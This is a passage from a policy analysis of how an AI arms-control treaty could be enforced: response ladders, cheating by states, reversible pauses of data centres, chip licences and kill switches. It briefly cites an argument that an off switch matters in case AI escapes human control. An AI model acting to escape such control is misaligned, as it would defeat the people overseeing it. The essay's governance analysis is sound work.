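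Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite view, that states will break treaties not backed by the threat of force. Scher and colleagues give a more specific reason for keeping the threat, which is that some governments may wrongly expect a recklessly built superintelligence to benefit them. The threat of an air strike might restrain such a government even though fear of the technology would not.

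The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Katzke and Futerman expect leaders to fear war, since a rival might attack their data centres. Their proposal thus keeps an attack as the top rung of the ladder without writing it down, and it includes few milder responses. Leaders would have to guess which projects would provoke an attack. That might be safe between two cautious governments with good intelligence about each other, but a written ladder is more useful when one government is unsure what the other will tolerate.

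### Signals and step-by-step cheating

Supporters of response ladders say that gradual escalation prevents war because each step shows how seriously a state takes the matter and gives the other side a chance to back down. A government that asks a question, then demands access and then cuts off chip supplies has made its concern clear three times without hurting anyone. The other side's responses also provide evidence, since a refused inspection would raise the estimated probability of a violation and prompt access could lower it.

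The Cuban quarantine supports this argument. Khrushchev could see what the navy was doing, the limits were public, and his ships could turn around. The signal worked because both sides understood it in much the same way. Cyberattacks are much harder to place on a ladder. An American agency might consider disabling the power plant beside a Chinese data centre a moderate step, while Chinese officials might see it as an attack on national infrastructure and the first move in a war. Agreeing on the order of the rungs in advance would help prevent such misunderstandings, so a ladder is worth negotiating even if its responses are never used.

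Critics reply that a ladder lets a cheat work out exactly how much it can get away with. A state can break the rules a little at a time, so that no single breach seems to justify a serious response. Strategists call this "salami tactics". Suppose each small violation does the other states 1 unit of harm and punishing it does them 2. They will let each one pass, and after ten violations they will have suffered 10 units of harm to avoid 2. If they announced that they would count violations together and act on the third, a violator could expect to get away with only two.

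AI offers many opportunities for this kind of cheating. A state could divide 1,000 chips among 63 rooms, each with no more than the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities. An inspector who found one room would see a legal stock of chips. Scher and colleagues anticipate this by forbidding states to network such stocks or move them to avoid monitoring, but whoever judged the case would have to work out that the rooms belonged together. The cheating might not begin as government policy. A national regulator under pressure could overlook an underreported training run, then a suspiciously poor result on a safety test, and so on until a laboratory was far over the limit.

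An accused state could also stall, because the draft does not say how many times it may send an incomplete explanation. Five rounds of questions, each with five days for an answer, would take 25 of the 29 days that the smaller site needs. Russia equipped several battalions with its banned missile during nearly six years of meetings.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject such agreements altogether. They argue that the United States and China are investing more in AI because it could make a state much more powerful. The prospect of that power could also tempt one side to cheat while the other complied. A slow ladder would then favour the cheat, because the honest side would stop its projects on the first day while the other continued through every round of talks. This is a serious objection to relying on patience, but a weaker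 one to inspections that a state can demand without the other's consent, since those would make cheating harder for both.

The record of arms control supports both sides. Quiet, low-level talks ended several disputes under the ABM Treaty before anyone considered a penalty. Such talks achieved much less when the accused state valued the forbidden weapon and could keep building it while it talked. None of these disputes had to be settled within weeks, so a violator would probably gain more by stalling over AI than these cases suggest.

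A ladder encourages cheating mainly when its lower rungs let the forbidden activity continue. The parties could reduce this problem by starting several steps at once. If they requested an explanation, called for an inspection and began preparing sanctions on the first day, a violator would gain nothing from a vague answer on day five. They could also choose the starting rung based on the time left and the strength of the evidence, so that the response to a suspected run with two days to go would not begin with an exchange of letters. Neither change would stop the chips during the first day or two, which is most of the time available at the larger site.

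## Reversible measures that buy time to check the evidence

An interim measure restricts a suspected project while others check the evidence, and they can lift it if the suspicion was wrong. It goes further than a request for an explanation, which leaves the chips running, but doesn't destroy them as an air strike would. For example, a data centre might switch off its chips for a week, then switch them on again once inspectors had found no violation.

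### How a pause changes the decision

An air strike had an evidence threshold, C ÷ (B + C), of 33% when it prevented twice as much harm at a guilty site (B = 2) as it did at an innocent one (C = 1). Suppose a pause prevents as much harm as the strike, because inspectors arrive during it and end the violation, but does only a hundredth of the damage if the alarm is false. Its threshold is

0.01 ÷ (2 + 0.01) = 0.5%.

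With one violator among 1,000 sites, a single alarm raises the probability of a violation to 1.8%, more than three times the threshold for the pause. With one violator among 10,000 sites, a single alarm raises it to only 0.2%, which is below the threshold, so the government should wait for a second alarm.

The value of a pause also depends on what inspectors could do without it. They might well reach the 1,000-chip site in time, because its run lasts 29 days. If an inspection alone would prevent 1.5 of the 2 units of harm, the pause adds only 0.5, and the threshold probability for pausing rises to 2%, slightly above the probability after one alarm. At the 10,000-chip site, inspectors would probably arrive after the run had finished, so nearly all the benefit would come from the pause.

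A pause also weakens the case for attacking early. In the earlier example, a government that needed a day to check the larger site did best to strike immediately if it was more than 54% sure, because the run might finish in the meantime. The threshold rises to 83% if a pause is certain to stop the run, and to 78% if it works nine times out of ten. A government that was 70% sure would therefore check first if it could pause the run, and bomb the site if it couldn't.

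The first pause can be very short. Suppose the 1,000 sites are all known data centres with 10,000 chips each, and one is secretly running a prohibited project. Assume also that a pause takes effect at once, that its harm to an innocent site is proportional to its length, and that a second, independent check takes a day.

| Rule | Chance of stopping the violator in time | Innocent sites paused | Net benefit |
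|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for a week after one alarm | 90% | 50 for a week | 1.3 |
| Run the second check, then pause if it also raises an alarm | 53% | 2 or 3 for a week | 1.0 |
| Pause for a day during the second check, then extend to a week if it raises an alarm | 81% | 47 for a day, 2 or 3 for a week | 1.5 |

Checking for a day before pausing does worst because about a third of the runs would finish in that time. Pausing for a day first does best because most innocent sites lose only that day.

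### What a week without chips would cost

The assumption that a pause does a hundredth of the damage of a strike can be compared with market prices. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rent of an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November. Idling 10,000 of them for a week would therefore cost

10,000 × 168 hours × $2.95 ≈ $5 million.

The 1,000-chip site would lose about $0.5 million. Newer chips cost more to idle. A week without 10,000 B300s, at $10.85 an hour each, would cost about $18 million. Buying 10,000 H100s cost roughly $310 million in 2025, so a week's rent on them is about 1.6% of the value of the chips that a strike would destroy. The strike would also wreck the building and might kill people or start a war, so a ratio of 1 to 100 between the harm from a week's idling and the harm from a strike is not unreasonable.

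These prices are uncertain. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of computing power in the weeks before the end of November. Earlier in the year, the market was so tight that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. When computing power is plentiful, the site's customers can rent elsewhere while their usual chips are off, but when it is scarce, they may find no replacement at a reasonable price.

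Rent also leaves out some of the harm. A hospital or a bank might depend on the site's AI services. The owner might miss a product launch, break contracts or lose customers for good, and would worry about what inspectors saw. A pause would do less harm to a permitted training run, because developers regularly save copies they can resume from. If these extra costs made a pause ten times as harmful, its threshold would be 4.8%. One alarm would be too little evidence, but two independent alarms, at 24%, would be more than enough.

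### Ways to pause a project

The speeds and states of readiness in the table are rough judgements.

| Measure | What it stops | How fast | How to undo it | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off under observation | All computing | Minutes to hours, if inspectors are nearby | Switch them on | Ready |
| Slowing the connections between chips | Large training runs, but not most services | Hours to days | Restore the connections | Partly ready |
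| Remote deactivation | All computing | Seconds to minutes | Send a code to reactivate the chips | Not secure against a state |
| Operating licences that lapse | All computing | When the licence expires | Renew the licence | Not secure against a state |
| Sealing a site and watching its exits | Removal of chips and drives | Hours to days | Remove the seals | Ready |
| Preserving logs and model files | Destruction of evidence | Hours | Withdraw the order | Mostly ready |
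| Suspending chip deliveries | Growth of the site | Days | Release the shipments | Ready |

Switching the chips off is the simplest measure. Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, owners must power down AI hardware whenever the treaty's technical body cannot be sure what the hardware is doing. Inspectors or approved instruments must then continually confirm that it stays off. The technical body may also order a pause if an approved training run shows worrying capabilities.

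Checking that the chips are off doesn't require great precision. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts, and a power meter would quickly show whether a site had kept most of them running. If the owner secretly kept 1% running, those 100 chips would need about 289 days to reach the draft's training limit.

Most of the delay would come from getting inspectors to the site. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Resident inspectors would be faster, and AI Frontiers argues that they could also make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. The United States already stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and does not allow slaughterhouses to operate without inspectors present. Under a similar rule, a data centre would have to switch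 off if its inspectors were expelled. A defiant state would ignore the rule, but doing so would make its intentions clear.

Article VII also allows milder restrictions. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does. Limiting the speed of connections between chips could therefore block a large training run while letting hospitals keep using existing models, which would greatly reduce the harm of a false alarm. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such restrictions. These limits will become less reliable if researchers find ways to train models with less communication between chips.

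#### Shutting chips off from a distance

With a remote off switch, the treaty's council could disable chips without sending inspectors. Article VII mentions this option for cases where the council cannot verify compliance. Four of the eight proposals include such switches, and three include operating licences that work without an internet connection. A licensed chip stops working unless it periodically receives a new code.

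A kill switch needs someone to send a command, which a violator might block by unplugging a cable. A chip's licence expires by itself, so isolating the site doesn't help the violator. If inspectors had to see a chip before its licence was renewed, expiry could even stop the chips at a site that nobody had found.

The length of the licence would then be crucial, because a violator would start its run just after a renewal. Weekly licences would stop the 1,000-chip site, but the 10,000-chip site could finish within 2.9 days, before its licence expired. Daily licences would stop both, but would leave permitted sites very little margin if the renewal system broke down. At the H100 price, idling all of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips for one day would cost about $1.4 billion in rent.

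None of this is ready for use against a capable government. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Aarne, Fist and Withers, which estimated that it would take two to five years to develop protections that could withstand skilled state agencies afraid of being caught tampering with them. Less secure versions might take only months. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still thought two to five years was the best estimate, so secure versions might arrive between late 2027 and 2030. Adding them to existing chips could take another year or two. Until then, a remote shut-off might work against a company, but probably not against a state that held the chips and had engineers to take them apart.

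#### Seals, records and deliveries

The other measures leave the chips running, so they are useful mainly alongside a shutdown. Seals show whether someone has opened a door or cabinet. The IAEA has more than 23,000 of them in place for nuclear inspections, along with over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Inspectors could also watch a site's exits. The INF Treaty allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of designated missile factories for 13 years, where they weighed departing vehicles and sometimes x-rayed them.

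An AI model is much harder to catch at a gate than a missile. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it out of the building in about 27 minutes. Inspectors who seal the doors to keep a model inside would also have to disconnect the network.

An order to preserve logs and saved models would keep the evidence intact. Inspectors could later rerun part of a declared project from one saved copy and check whether the result matches the next. On the first day, the owner could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, which would expose any later change to the file without revealing its contents. The order would also protect innocent owners, since good records may be their best defence. But saved copies of a dangerous model are a risk, so they would need to stay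 under joint guard.

Governments and companies can suspend chip deliveries right away. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners in November 2026 to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, as Washington tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced chips. The MIRI draft would make suspension easy, because every transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Like the 1962 quarantine, a suspension would not affect what had already arrived.

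If a shutdown took effect within a day of the first sign, the rest of the MIRI procedure could take much longer. With the chips off, a council could take 20 days to decide, which was too slow for even the smaller site when the chips kept running.

### Pauses that governments and courts have ordered

The United States took something like an interim measure on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

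Scher and colleagues note that under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the country. That may help explain how an export rule, which normally concerns sales abroad, could take a product off the market altogether. An executive order the same month had called for voluntary cooperation with AI companies and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

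The case shows that a government can stop the use of an advanced AI system and allow it again within three weeks, without destroying anything. Enforcing a treaty would be harder. The Commerce Department had authority over an American company, whereas an accused state could refuse to comply. The department also knew exactly whose models it wanted withdrawn, and it could act and reverse itself without another country's vote. The models restricted in June were finished products that customers were already using, but a treaty would usually have to stop a training run before it produced a finished model. A company restricted under a law written for other purposes may also have little idea what evidence would end the restriction, so a treaty should specify that evidence in advance.

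The International Court of Justice can order a state to hold off from an action while a case continues, without first deciding who is right. It can do so only if the claim is plausible, the matter is urgent and the threatened harm is irreparable. A pause in a suspected AI project would follow the same reasoning, with a low standard of proof for a temporary step and a much higher one for the final judgement.

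The court can act within a day. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, and the court issued an order the next day. Arizona executed him anyway, on the same day as the order. In 2001 the court ruled that such orders are legally binding.

North Korea's nuclear freeze had a similar weakness. From 1994, IAEA seals and cameras helped inspectors confirm that its plutonium plants were idle. In December 2002, North Korea removed this equipment and expelled the inspectors. The seals could not keep the plants shut, but breaking them gave other governments a clear warning. At the largest AI sites, governments would have only hours to respond to such a warning.

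### Sites that a pause cannot reach

Most of these measures, like the response ladders, are useless against a site that nobody has found.

A suspicious but undeclared building is only slightly easier. The accusers may know its address but not what is inside, and the host state may deny that it contains AI chips. Cutting the building's electricity would stop any training run, but it might also shut down a hospital or a factory. An aluminium smelter that loses power for more than several hours can suffer lasting damage as the metal solidifies in its cells. The harm of a mistake would then be far above 0.01, and the pause would no longer be fully reversible. It is better to start by watching the building's exits and demanding a quick look inside, and to cut the power only if the state refuses.

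Licences built into chips could eventually cover hidden sites, but only if the chips there were new enough to have them. Roughly one million AI chips are untraceable. If a fifth of those still working wore out each year, about 330,000 would be left after five years, enough for 33 sites of the larger size.

Designers of AI agreements therefore want to register chips early, while the largest clusters are still easy to find. This is sensible, but interim measures will then work best at sites whose owners have already agreed to inspections, and worst at the sites a determined violator would choose.

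### Who controls the off switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the ability to halt AI development on demand an "Off Switch". It includes laws and institutions as well as hardware, and they argue that it would be valuable even to people who doubt that AI will escape human control. They rate the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt and high in a world where states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Although they support the idea, they rate the risk of locking in a harmful political order, such as a lasting global dictatorship, as medium even under a halt. This risk matters because whoever controlled the switch could use it against political opponents or economic rivals.

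A system that can disable a country's AI chips would also be an attractive target for hackers, including criminals and the country's enemies. The chips' owners would have a motive to make the system fail, and Scher and colleagues think that current technology probably has weaknesses that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Manual switches in the data centre are slower, but nobody can hack them from abroad.

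One of the designers' replies is to make the power mutual. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that each side would expect retaliation if it misused its switch. They also describe a licensing system in which new chips would need continuing approval from several countries. They offer both ideas mainly as ways to discourage states from leaving the treaty, and their kill switches would shut the chips off permanently.

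Permanent shutdown would be a bad interim measure because a mistake would do nearly as much damage as bombing the chips, and because it could recreate the fear of a surprise attack. In the earlier model of mutual fear, halving the damage from a surprise attack doubled the threshold for striking first, so a temporary shut-off would be much less dangerous. Each side's switch should also keep working after its own chips are shut off, because otherwise the side that acted first could prevent retaliation.

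It could help to make the technical body a third keyholder, so that a shutdown needs approval from two of the three: the United States, China and the technical body. If either country accused the other, they would probably disagree about a shutdown, and the technical body would decide. It could do so within hours, and neither country could act alone. As with inspections, the treaty would have to stop an accused council member from vetoing the decision, at least for the first week or two, when a mistaken pause does the least harm.

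### Repeated alarms and endless pauses

Owners may tolerate one unnecessary pause but not a series. If a monthly check has a 5% false alarm rate and each month's errors are independent, 46% of innocent sites will face at least one pause within a year. In practice, the errors would probably cluster at a few sites with unusual but harmless features, and their owners would be especially angry. Inspectors could reduce the problem by recording each innocent explanation so that the same feature doesn't set off the alarm again.

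Compensating owners would also help. In the earlier example, pausing 50 innocent sites for a week costs about $250 million in rent. Pausing them for a day, and extending the pause to a week only at the two or three sites that a second alarm also flags, costs about $46 million. If this happened every month, compensation would cost about $550 million a year instead of $3 billion. The treaty's members could afford that, although some owners would want far more than rent.

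A pause can also last much longer than anyone intended, because officials may be blamed for a catastrophe if they lift it too early but face only complaints from the owner if they keep it. The harm from a pause accumulates, so a longer pause should require stronger evidence. If the harm at an innocent site is 0.01 a week, the thresholds are as follows.

| Length of pause | Evidence threshold |
|---|---|
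| 1 week | 0.5% |
| 4 weeks | 2% |
| 13 weeks | 6% |
| 1 year | 21% |

A single alarm, at 1.8%, can therefore justify a pause of less than four weeks.

The usual remedy is a fixed expiry date, like the 30-day limit on emergency changes in the MIRI draft. But a guilty state could delay the inspectors until the pause expired and then finish its run. The parties could prevent this by starting the countdown only when inspectors get full access. Stalling would then only lengthen the pause, which would give an innocent owner a good reason to let inspectors in quickly. Any extension should require new evidence, because otherwise a party could keep the site closed indefinitely by repeating its original suspicion.

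### When a pause looks like an attack

If thousands of chips suddenly stopped working, their owner might not know whether the treaty's officials or a hostile government had switched them off. The confusion would be worse if the data centre also served the armed forces, because military leaders might assume that other systems would be attacked next, and respond before that happened.

To lower this risk, a treaty official could announce the pause's start, length and reason through an agreed channel, and the site's own staff could then turn off the chips while inspectors watched. That might take a few hours longer than a remote command, but it would look much less like sabotage. Article VII would also let sensitive sites have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. This might persuade a military to accept some oversight, though it would probably still refuse to let foreigners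 switch off its computers.

The accuser could also idle an equal number of its own chips for the same period. For 10,000 H100s this would cost about $5 million a week, a small sum for a government that sincerely feared a violation. Idling the chips would show that the accuser was not just trying to get ahead and would discourage frivolous accusations. But idling 10,000 chips would have little effect on a country with millions, so an accused state with far fewer might want the accuser to idle a number proportional to its total stock.

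The accuser would also need to keep its intelligence agencies out of the site's networks until the inspection was over. The agencies would be reluctant to agree, because they would want to watch that site most.
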